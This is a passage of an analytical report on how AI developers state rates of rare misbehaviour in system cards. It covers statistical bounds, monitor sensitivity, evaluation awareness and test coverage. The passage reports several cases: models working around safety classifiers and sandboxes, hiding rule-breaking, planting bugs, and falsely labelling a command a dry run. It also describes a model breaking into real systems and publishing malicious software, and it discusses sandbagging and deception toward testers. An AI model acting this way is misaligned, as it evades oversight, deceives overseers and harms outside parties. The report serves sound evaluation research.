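Suppose a developer finds no cases of a behaviour in three successive models, after searching 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million completions. Replacing the results with zero gives three identical perfect scores. Replacing them with half the limit gives 0.0075%, 0.00075% and 0.000075%, which looks like a hundredfold improvement, although the results differ only in the size of the search.

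Averages that include "no cases found" results are also uncertain. If three products have measured rates of 0.004%, 0.006% and 0.008%, and the developer found no cases in 20,000 completions from each of two others, the data are compatible with an average of 0.0036%, which counts the two as zero, and with one of 0.0096%, which counts them at their upper limits of 0.015%.

### Three system cards

Anthropic published rarity figures in three system cards between April and September 2026.

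| System card | Figure | Behaviour | Comparison with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Below 0.001% of interactions | Breaking a rule and hiding it (earlier versions of the model) | None |
| Opus 5, July | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Getting around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or accessing a service illegitimately | "comparable" |
| Fable 5.1, September | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Working around safety classifiers or permission checks | "probably below" |

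Anthropic does not give the number of cases, the number of completions searched, the monitors' sensitivity or a confidence interval alongside any of these figures. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic refers readers to its earlier risk update on Mythos Preview for the monitoring method.

All three figures are best read as observed rates of flagged cases. The monitors found cases, and Anthropic describes several of them. It writes that it "saw" a behaviour in less than a certain share of completions, according to its monitoring pipeline, and gives no confidence level. In Currie's terms, the behaviours are above the decision limit, but Anthropic has not published a measurement of how common they are.

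The rules for counting a case also affect these figures. Anthropic counts a misleading answer from Opus 5 only if it is at least as severe as a published example. In that example, the model's result matched none of the options in a multiple-choice question, so it guessed one and left out part of its calculation because the full version would have exposed the mismatch. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts attempted workarounds even when its safeguards blocked them, so the figure is not a rate of successful workarounds.

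The Mythos Preview card uses several units and kinds of figure. Anthropic puts cover-ups by earlier versions below 0.001% of interactions, but also below one in a million (0.0001%) transcripts from its coding tool. Both can be true if the units or the material differ. It puts attempts to get around restrictions below 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviours below 0.0002%. For attempts to manipulate an automated judge, it gives a count ("fewer than 10 such instances") without a total.

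Anthropic's review of the same model's training gives estimates instead of upper limits. In a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. "About 0.01%" is more informative than "fewer than 0.01%", which would also be true if the rate were far lower. If the sample contained 300,000 episodes, 0.01% would be 30 cases, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.007% to 0.014%.

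### Working out a minimum total

Even when the totals are missing, a reader can work out a minimum for the number of completions searched. If the monitors found at least k cases and the observed rate is below c, they must have searched more than k/c completions.

Anthropic describes at least two clearly dishonest cases from earlier versions of Mythos Preview. When asked to look for security flaws, the model sometimes planted flaws in the software and presented them as if they had already been there. In another case, it labelled a command a dry run although the command would have posted a real comment. For two cases to be less than 0.0002% of the completions searched, the search must have covered more than a million. The same calculation from the cards' figures gives more than 50,000 completions for Opus 5, based on at least five attempts to get around restrictions at a rate below 0.01%, and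 more than 400,000 for Fable 5.1, based on at least four erratic actions at a rate below 0.001%. The real totals may be far larger.

This also gives a rough upper bound for behaviours that the Mythos Preview monitors did not find, such as sandbagging. If the monitors searched the same million completions for sandbagging and would have caught every case, the bound is 3 in a million, or 0.0003%. If they would have caught only 10% of cases, it is 0.003%. Both bounds cover several versions of the model together and may not hold for the final one.

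The right unit for long-horizon strategic deception is the session, not the completion, because the model would have to keep up the deception over a whole session. If sessions average 200 completions, a million completions contain 5,000 sessions. The upper bound is then 3 in 5,000, or 0.06% of sessions, even with perfect monitors.

### Comparing models below the same ceiling

Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both have rates below 0.01%. Opus 5's rate could be 0.009% and Fable 5.1's 0.0001%, or the other way round. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 circumvents restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, and that Fable 5.1 probably does so less often than Mythos 5. Together, these statements imply that Fable 5.1 probably circumvents restrictions less often than Opus 5, but the published figures neither support nor contradict that.

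Anthropic may have enough completions to support a comparison of this kind. Kaur calculated that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 prompts per model, which would produce about 37 cases in one model and 18 in the other. Detecting a drop from 0.008% to 0.004% takes the same number of cases, and therefore about 460,000 completions per model. Fable 5.1's total was at least 400,000.

Even with enough data, the comparison would be unfair if the conditions had changed. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 may distort the user's intentions slightly more often when it instructs subagents (model instances that it starts to do part of a task). It adds that changes to Anthropic's internal safeguards and to the subagents' instructions could explain the difference.

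Readers can check a comparison when Anthropic prints the counts. In its test of prompt injection against models that operate a computer through the screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic correctly considers the difference indistinguishable from noise. If the models were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, seven successes would split at least this strongly in Fable 5.1's favour 23% of the time.

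Another pair of counts in that card shows why it matters whether a figure is an observed rate or an upper bound. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Anthropic's safeguards had handed to an older model, and in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The older model has the lower observed rate (0.06% against 0.07%), but its upper bound is higher (0.29% against 0.17%) because it had fewer runs.

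Anthropic also gave a denominator for one result on the later Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If each model ran 1,800 independent scenarios, the standard error of the difference between the two lowest rates is about 0.6 percentage points. The 0.2-point gap between them could easily be chance, but the drop from 21% is far too large to be.

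These percentages can't be compared with the "fewer than 0.01%" figure, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, which is seldom true of ordinary work. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, while Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

### From "not detected" to "absent"

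Summarising a null result can broaden it. In the body of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring surfaced no "overtly malicious actions" or "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion". The summary shortens these to "malicious actions" and "oversight evasion". The claim is still limited to what monitoring surfaced, but it covers much more behaviour.

The wider claim is hard to defend. In one case the monitors found, a safety classifier wrongly blocked an intermediate snapshot of Opus 5 from submitting a code change. The model ran the classifier itself, repeatedly splitting the input to find what had triggered it, and then worked around the trigger. Many readers would call that oversight evasion, though not a long-horizon strategy. Anthropic kept the words "overtly" and "long-horizon strategic" in the September summary for Fable 5.1.

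A summary can also make a figure less precise. In the body of the September card, Anthropic says the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.001% of completions. The summary groups this behaviour with more common ones under "fewer than 0.01%", which is true but sets the upper limit ten times higher.

The Mythos Preview card goes further, from reporting no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals to stating a belief that the model has no significant ones. Anthropic reports that its review of training transcripts "did not observe any sign of unexpected coherent goals", and lists among its main findings that it did not find significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The introduction states, "We believe that it does not have any significant coherent misaligned goals". The accompanying risk update also states that Anthropic does not believe the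 model has dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risks it is most concerned about.

"We believe" marks this as a judgement, and the company had other evidence, including analysis of the model's internal activity. The conclusion could well be correct, but someone who reads only the introduction cannot judge how much the null results contribute to it.

Outside accounts can also drop qualifications. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog post on monkfrom.earth, applies the 0.001% figure for cover-ups to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives that figure for earlier versions and found no clear case in the final one, so the post makes the final model look worse than Anthropic's evidence does. The newsletter kenhuangus keeps "early versions" and adds that the cases were rare "but detected", which correctly presents the figure as an observed rate. Neither passage turns a finding of no cases into a claim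 that none exist.

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, finds a similar loss of detail in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as low risk in voice and only "marginally" medium in text, but the overall label was "Medium". Samadi expects such a label to spread more easily than its qualifications. Samadi accepts that public documents must compress their evidence, as long as readers can still reconstruct the main steps from the test to the claim. Without the count and the total, readers of a figure such as "fewer than 0.01%" cannot reconstruct even the division that produced it.

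### Completions, sessions and scale

Even a very low rate produces many cases in a heavily used model. At the 0.01% ceiling, or one case per 10,000 completions, ten million completions contain 1,000 cases on average. At 0.001%, they contain 100. If 0.01% is the rate of flagged cases and the monitors catch only half of the real ones, the expected number of real cases is 2,000.

The share of sessions affected can be much higher than the share of completions. Suppose each session consists of 200 completions, so that ten million completions make up 50,000 sessions. If every one of the 1,000 cases falls in a different session, 2% of sessions contain a case. If the cases are independent, a few sessions contain more than one, and the share is

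1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 = 1.98%

If each affected session contains ten cases, only 100 sessions are affected, or 0.2%. Some clustering is likely. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked the access it needed for its task, or when a bug or an outage blocked it. These obstacles often last for much of a session, so a model that tries once may try again.

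The table shows the highest share of sessions that could contain a case, for different session lengths.

| Rate per completion | 50 completions | 200 completions | 1,000 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

If a newer model works alone for longer, the rate of cases per completion can stay the same while the rate per session rises. A developer could truthfully report "fewer than 0.01% of completions" for two successive models even if the share of sessions with a case rose from 2% to nearly 10%.

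Routine steps such as reading files also lower the rate per completion, because they add to the total without giving the model an opportunity to commit a violation. The rate per session is usually more useful to a customer who wants to know how often a piece of work will go wrong. A customer who runs five sessions of 200 completions each week produces 52,000 completions a year and, at the 0.01% ceiling, should expect about five cases.

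## Whether the result holds outside the test

A developer that knows its number of independent trials and its catch rate can put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs under test conditions. But it usually wants to make a claim about real use, where customers bring other tasks, work for longer and sometimes try to cause harm. No number of clean trials can support that claim without a further assumption.

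Kaur considers a model that misbehaves in only one kind of situation. That situation could make up a tiny share of the test but nearly all of actual use. The test would then probably find no cases, even though almost every real session contained one. To rule this out, the developer needs a linking assumption, which states how the situations in the test relate to those in use.

### Putting the assumption into numbers

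A usable linking assumption has two parts. The first is that no situation in the test is more than w times as common in use as it is in the test. The second is that situations missing from the test make up no more than a share u of use. Together they give

rate in use ≤ u + w × upper bound from the test

Without other evidence about the missing situations, the model might misbehave in all of them, so the whole of u counts towards the limit. The table shows the result when w is 5.

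| Share of use missing from the test (u) | 520 clean trials | 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.15% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 10.1% |

If the test covers every kind of situation in use, running 19 times as many trials lowers the limit by about the same factor. But if the test leaves out a tenth of use, the limit barely falls, and the developer would gain more from adding a missing kind of situation than from any number of further trials of the kinds already tested. The developer may have good reasons to expect a low rate in the situations it left out, but the clean trials don't provide them.

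Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur scored similarity in two ways, by the words the texts share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, and Kaur concludes that even together they do not represent ordinary traffic.

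These scores cannot be converted into w or u, since a query can be unlike anything in a benchmark and still be harmless. They do show that a developer has to defend its linking assumption. They cover only ordinary traffic. People who write benchmarks of harmful requests want them to resemble what attackers send, and they may succeed even if the benchmarks look nothing like ordinary queries. Kaur could not check this because there is no large public collection of real attacks. The measured gap therefore weakens an AdvBench-based claim about ordinary customers, but it is not evidence for or against a claim about attackers.

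A model can also learn to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Attackers have bypassed refusals by putting a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role play. Kaur suggests that developers report how consistently a model responds to reworded requests, and how much more often attacks succeed when they are of types that the developer held back from the main test.

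### Conversations, interfaces and settings

Benchmark prompts are usually single messages with no follow-up. In its paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argues that such tests miss risks that build up gradually. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that a model that copes with the first message "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam pretends to be looking for a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question seems harmless on its own, and only the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people.

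Anthropic recommends that a second model play the user and react to what the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate, so each trial is a whole conversation rather than a single reply. Suppose a model gives an inappropriate reply to 0.1% of first messages and 5% of fifth messages. A test of 520 first messages would have a 59% chance of finding no cases. With 100 five-message conversations, that chance would be less than 1%.

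Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over several messages. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the multi-message attacks succeeded nearly 25% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, roughly nine times as often as single messages. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18% with single messages to 73% with several. Anthropic's models had single-message rates in the low single digits and multi-message rates of 11% to 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the lowest multi-message rate, about 8%.

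A developer cannot multiply a single-message bound by a standard factor to get a bound for conversations, because the factor differs between models and is below one for some. It can also depend on a model's settings. 88% of multi-message attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and about half as many succeeded with it on. Finding no cases in one mode would therefore be poor evidence about what happens when customers use the other.

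The result can also depend on the interface. In Anthropic's pilot tests, Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface and helped with some kinds of misuse that it rarely or never helped with in text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that the company found similar results for the previous model, Opus 4.5, in the same environment. Text-only tests had given little sign of the problem in either model.

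The obvious remedy is to make tests more like use, which also makes them more varied. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, points out that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. More varied tests cover more of use and reduce u, but they leave fewer trials of each kind, so the bound for any one situation is weaker. Given the table above, the added coverage is usually worth the weaker bounds until u is small.

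### When the model recognises the test

A model can notice differences between a test and real use that the test's designers missed. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can tell evaluation from deployment and whether they tend to do so. The models tested work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, where they have opportunities to sabotage safety research. The distinction matters because a model that can spot a test when asked, but seldom considers the question, is less likely to behave differently in a test.

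Suppose that the model recognises a share a of the tests and never shows the target behaviour in those. Only the remaining trials could have revealed it, so with a detector of sensitivity s the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s × (1 − a))

With 10,000 clean trials and a perfect detector, the bound is 0.03% if the model recognises none of the trials as tests, 0.3% if it recognises 90% of them and 3% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound.

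A developer is likely to underestimate *a*, the share of tests the model recognises. The easiest method is to count how often the model's reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, but this misses every test it recognises silently. If the reasoning mentions testing in 30% of transcripts but the model recognises 90% of the tests, the developer will calculate a bound of 0.043% when the right figure is 0.3%. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

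The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. OpenAI observes that more capable models get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to test a particular behaviour. The tests that offer the clearest opportunity to misbehave may therefore be the ones a model recognises most easily. If they are, the trials it mistakes for real use would mostly offer little opportunity to misbehave, and the true bound would be weaker than the one the formula gives.

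Positive controls do not solve this problem, because the control may be less aware of tests than the model under study. The red-team campaign described earlier succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. The evaluators might have measured the 90% on reference models that did not recognise the campaign, whereas an unsafe version of the target would recognise it 80% of the time and then behave well. The campaign would then succeed against the unsafe target only 18% of the time. Its failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.90, or 0.91, and would lower the reader's probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 48%, instead of to 10%. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the sandbagging concern for the calculation.

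Running more tests may not help either. If a model decides to behave well whenever it infers that it is in a test, each test it recognises shows the same decision again, so a hundred such tests are closer to one trial than to a hundred independent trials. Kaur uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to show that results that depend on the model's safety only through that decision cannot carry more information about its safety than the decision does.

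These problems get worse if newer models are better at recognising tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also notes that a new generation of models may easily identify as artificial an environment that seemed realistic to the previous one, so a developer has to measure awareness again for each model. Developers try to keep up by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds such changes to the company's automated auditing tool, and Kumari reports that Anthropic also builds scenarios from real internal transcripts.

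### Recognition can change behaviour in either direction

When OpenAI compared test cases with similar cases in actual use, models that often engaged in "metagaming" (reasoning about the test and what it rewards) respected warnings more often in use than in the tests. One might expect the opposite, since a model that recognises a test could behave better in it. For these models, the tests overstated how often they would ignore warnings, so a clean result would have been stronger evidence than it appeared. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though the rates differed.

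In September 2026, Anthropic reported a more troubling version of the same effect in an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

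Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model expressed the belief that the situation was at least partly fake. Anthropic found no run in which a model did severe harm while stating that both the computer systems and the people were real.

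The models that produced that null result were in fact in a simulation. The result is reassuring about real systems only if the models can be relied on to recognise them, and Mythos 5 could not be. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the real incident by itself, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic added more signs of reality at one point in the transcript, the share of replays in which the model admitted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting against outside targets about as often as before. It consistently abandoned its original plan only when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet.

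Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of its training environments are simulations. A developer that reports "no harmful actions when the model believed the situation was real" should therefore report how often the model recognises a real situation. If it recognises only 10% of them, the null result covers only that 10%.

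### Would a deceptive model leave the same record?

Evaluation awareness raises a more general objection to system cards. A misaligned model that recognised every test and behaved well in it would produce nearly the same test results as an aligned model. The system card is therefore about as likely to be written for one as for the other, so it gives almost no evidence about which of the two the developer has.

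The objection is correct about that comparison, but a reader usually has other hypotheses to consider. A reader might think a model is 85% likely to be well behaved, 10% likely to misbehave both in tests and in use, and 5% likely to misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it. Suppose the developer's tests would catch the second kind of model 95% of the time and never catch the third. After a clean result, the probabilities are about 94%, 0.6% and 5.5%. The tests were worth running, because the chance that the model misbehaves at all has fallen from 15% to 6%. But the third hypothesis has become slightly more likely and now accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so further tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that risk.

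A related problem arises even if the model has no intention to deceive. In NPR's account, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before deciding on a release. A fix might remove the behaviour everywhere, or only in situations like those in the tests, and the model would pass those tests either way. If four out of five fixes are narrow, a reader who sees the model pass the tests that guided the fix should still put the chance that it is narrow at 80%.

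Held-out tests, which the developer does not use to guide training, can distinguish a narrow fix from a general one. If a narrow fix has a 50% chance of failing a held-out test and a general one always passes, a clean result lowers the probability of a narrow fix from 80% to 67%. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such tests under controlled access. But a held-out test still measures behaviour in a test, so it does not help if the model recognises that it is being tested.

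One reply to the objection is that a model would have to learn to deceive its testers, and would probably make mistakes while learning. Developers could see those mistakes because they test many snapshots of each model as well as its weaker predecessors. If there were a 70% chance that testers would have caught such a model at some stage, finding no such mistakes would have a likelihood ratio of 0.3.

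This reply has some force, but recent system cards do contain such mistakes. Earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules and tried to hide it, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final version. One would see the same result whether the later training had removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it better. To tell which happened, a reader needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests.

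Kumari reports that Anthropic intends to maintain lines of argument of this kind, such as monitoring deployed models. Monitoring is the more natural answer to the objection, because a model that behaves well only in tests has to misbehave in use for its deception to do harm. If monitoring had a 50% chance of catching either kind of misbehaving model, finding nothing would lower the probability that the model in the example is deceptive from 5.5% to 2.8%. Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour in the exercise where its audit missed a deliberately misaligned model.

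Monitoring depends on a linking assumption too, because Anthropic monitors mostly its own staff's use, and a model might behave differently with customers or wait for an opportunity that staff never give it. Monitors can also miss serious cases. When Anthropic tested its offline monitor on three of the four break-ins, it found that the monitor would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5. And misbehaviour that monitoring finds may already have done the harm that tests before release are supposed to prevent.

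The other source of evidence is the model's internal activity, which Anthropic examined by using two tools on the transcripts of the break-ins. A natural language autoencoder turns a pattern of internal activity into a paragraph describing it. The template lens compares the pattern with the average pattern that comes before a given word in a large body of text. If both tools point to the same concept, Anthropic treats this as meaningful evidence that the model was representing it. For Mythos 5, the tools gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

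At present, finding "no sign of deception in the model's internal activity" can support a conclusion that the model is safe but is not enough to establish it. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can produce false content and that the template lens only gives scores for single words. It still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than either tool. Readers would also need to know how often the tools detect deception in models known to deceive. The tools' advantage is that when a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its internal activity may be harder for the model to alter than its output.

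### Cases that earlier testing missed in 2026

Several cases in 2026 bear on how often clean results fail in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company suspended access to it.

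OpenAI once told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the public project it was working on were to submit results through GitHub, a code-hosting site, and the model decided to follow those instead. It took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on this step. A test that stopped every run after 30 minutes would have found no such case, however many times OpenAI repeated it.

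OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is direct evidence for a linking assumption, at least for failures like those the tests were based on. OpenAI restored access and reports that it has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. It does not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot use this null result to calculate a bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

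The four break-ins by Anthropic's models are a more complicated case. The company's system cards had already described milder forms of the same behaviour. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But the company writes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no intended solution within the permitted targets. Such exercises belonged to u in the linking assumption.

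The incidents did happen inside tests, though, in cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computers. Runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August, and the evidence was in its stored transcripts for months before anybody looked for it.

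The September system card credits outside evaluators with catching recent incidents, but Anthropic says it found these four through its own searches. The first search found three incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. Rep. Casar asked in a letter whether those were the only ones, and they were not. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap only while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

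Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". The four known incidents serve as positive controls, and finding all four gives a 97.5% lower confidence limit of 40% on the search's sensitivity. If there were seven more incidents, a search with 40% sensitivity would miss all seven about 3% of the time. This is slightly above the 2.5% chance of error allowed for each part of the calculation, so the search does not quite rule out seven missed incidents. The 40% limit may also be too high, because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like before it designed the search.

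Anthropic also changed its interpretation. Its first report, on 30 July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning suggested they believed their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

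The incidents also show how much a rate can depend on the situation. The first three involved six runs, or about 0.004% of the 141,000 that Anthropic searched, while Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of the simulated runs. The figures measure different things, since the first covers several models and the second comes from an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour. Still, a developer that saw only the first figure might consider the behaviour extremely rare, when it may be common in a situation that seldom arises. Anthropic does not know how often the necessary conditions occur in ordinary use.

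The table sets these cases beside two others, Mythos Preview's 24-hour review and the sandbox flaw that Fable 5 exploited.

| Case | Why earlier testing missed it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Worst behaviours of early Mythos Preview versions | The review included few very long sessions | Monitoring of internal use |
| Fable 5 reading files outside its sandbox | Nobody had searched the results for it | A partner found it in Fable 5.1 and went back to older results |
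| Anthropic's four break-ins | Alignment tests lacked the situation, and nobody had searched the cybersecurity transcripts | Anthropic's searches of stored transcripts |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Existing tests did not capture what it did over long periods of work | Monitored internal use |

In the Fable 5 case and the break-ins, the evidence was already in the results, and a wider search would have found it sooner. In the other two cases, a better search of the test results would not have been enough, because the tests gave the model too little time or too few occasions to show the behavior. A developer that learns of a miss should find out which problem it had before deciding whether to search its transcripts again or design new tests.

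### What the misses do not reveal

These cases show that testing before release can miss serious behaviour, at more than one company and with several models. They are a reason to be less confident that an alignment audit will almost always give warning. But they do not show how often a clean result is wrong. Four wrong results would be alarming out of ten but a good record out of 1,000. Nobody has counted the clean results that were right, because nothing happens afterwards to draw attention to them.

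A list of incidents that followed clean audits makes any audit look worse than it is, because it leaves out the audits that worked. If an audit had given warning, Anthropic could have changed the model or the test before an incident occurred, and the model would not appear on the list. This is a problem for using the break-ins as positive controls for the pre-release audits, even though we now know that the behaviour was there. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 without any warning of it, which would happen only 1% of the time if each audit had an independent 90% chance of giving one. But this calculation ignores how the two models were selected, so it overstates the evidence against the audits.

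There is also a bias in the other direction, since some "no cases found" results may be wrong without anyone having noticed. Fable 5's exploit might have stayed unknown if a single case had not turned up in a later model. If a model uses an exploit in one of every 3,000 trials, a search of 1,000 trials would find nothing 72% of the time.

Doctors check negative test results by following the patients to see how many turn out to have the disease. A developer could do the same by listing every "no cases found" statement at release, continuing to search for each behaviour in actual use for a fixed period, and reporting how many statements it had to withdraw. If it withdrew six out of 40, the estimated failure rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 30%. The count would include only failures that the follow-up detected, so the developer would also have to measure the sensitivity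 of that search.

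## Behaviours too rare to find by sampling

A behaviour can be too rare for any practical test to find and still happen often enough to matter. If a model gives a billion responses a day and one in a million is harmful, it produces 1,000 harmful responses daily. A test of 100,000 prompts would find no harmful responses about 90% of the time. Developers need another way to learn about behaviours this rare, because enlarging the test is not realistic.

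### The feasibility boundary

Kaur works out where the problem begins by turning the sample-size formula round. The developer starts from N, the largest number of independent trials it can afford, and solves for the rate:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

As before, τ is the likelihood ratio that a clean result has to reach, and r is the lower of two rates divided by the higher. If N is 100,000 and r and τ are both one half, the boundary is 0.693/50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000.

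A τ of one half is a lenient standard, because it requires only that a reader who started at 50% end at 33%. For rates below the boundary, 100,000 clean trials cannot meet even this standard. At a rate of one in a million, they lower the reader's probability only from 50% to 49%. The table gives the boundary for other budgets and standards, in cases per million trials.

| Affordable trials | Halve the odds | Cut the odds tenfold | Cut the odds a hundredfold |
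|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 460 | 920 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 46 | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

How many trials a developer can run depends on the kind of trial. In the cybersecurity evaluations where Anthropic's models broke into real systems, a run could take 10 hours or more, so 100,000 runs of that length would take at least a million hours of model time. A developer who can manage only 1,000 runs has a boundary of about 0.14%.

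The formula assumes independent trials. If prompts come in clusters, the effective sample size replaces N. With a design effect of 3.4, 100,000 prompts provide about as much information as 29,000 independent ones, and the boundary rises to 4.7 in 100,000.

It also takes the scoring rule as fixed, but a broader rule may give a rate above the boundary. Suppose a model secretly copies data out of its sandbox once in a million sessions but looks for a way to do so once in 1,000. A test of 100,000 sessions would probably find no copying, but it would find about 100 cases of looking. If the test found no cases of looking either, that would be strong evidence against copying too, provided the model must look before it can copy.

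Kaur does not claim that any particular danger lies below the boundary, since the rates for the most catastrophic kinds of misuse are largely unmeasured. If one does, Kaur advises the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other evidence. Kaur says an adaptive method would overturn the result if the amount of testing it needed grew more slowly than 1/p as the behaviour became rarer.

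### The same argument about aircraft software

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), arguing that standard statistical methods cannot show that failures are very rare without impractically long testing. Aviation regulators, for example, expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

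Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), gave a rule of thumb. If a program has run for t hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has roughly a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A similar rule applies to AI tests. Starting from a uniform prior, after n clean trials the probability that the next m are clean too is

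(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 100,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 100,000 will also be clean is 50%. The chance falls to 9% for the next million and 0.01% for the next billion. A reader with good reason to expect a very low rate would calculate better odds, but most of that confidence would come from the prior, so the developer would have to defend the prior rather than the test.

### Making the behaviour more likely

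A developer can instead build the test around a situation in which the behaviour is much more likely, measure the rate there and reason back:

rate in use = share of use in that situation × rate within it

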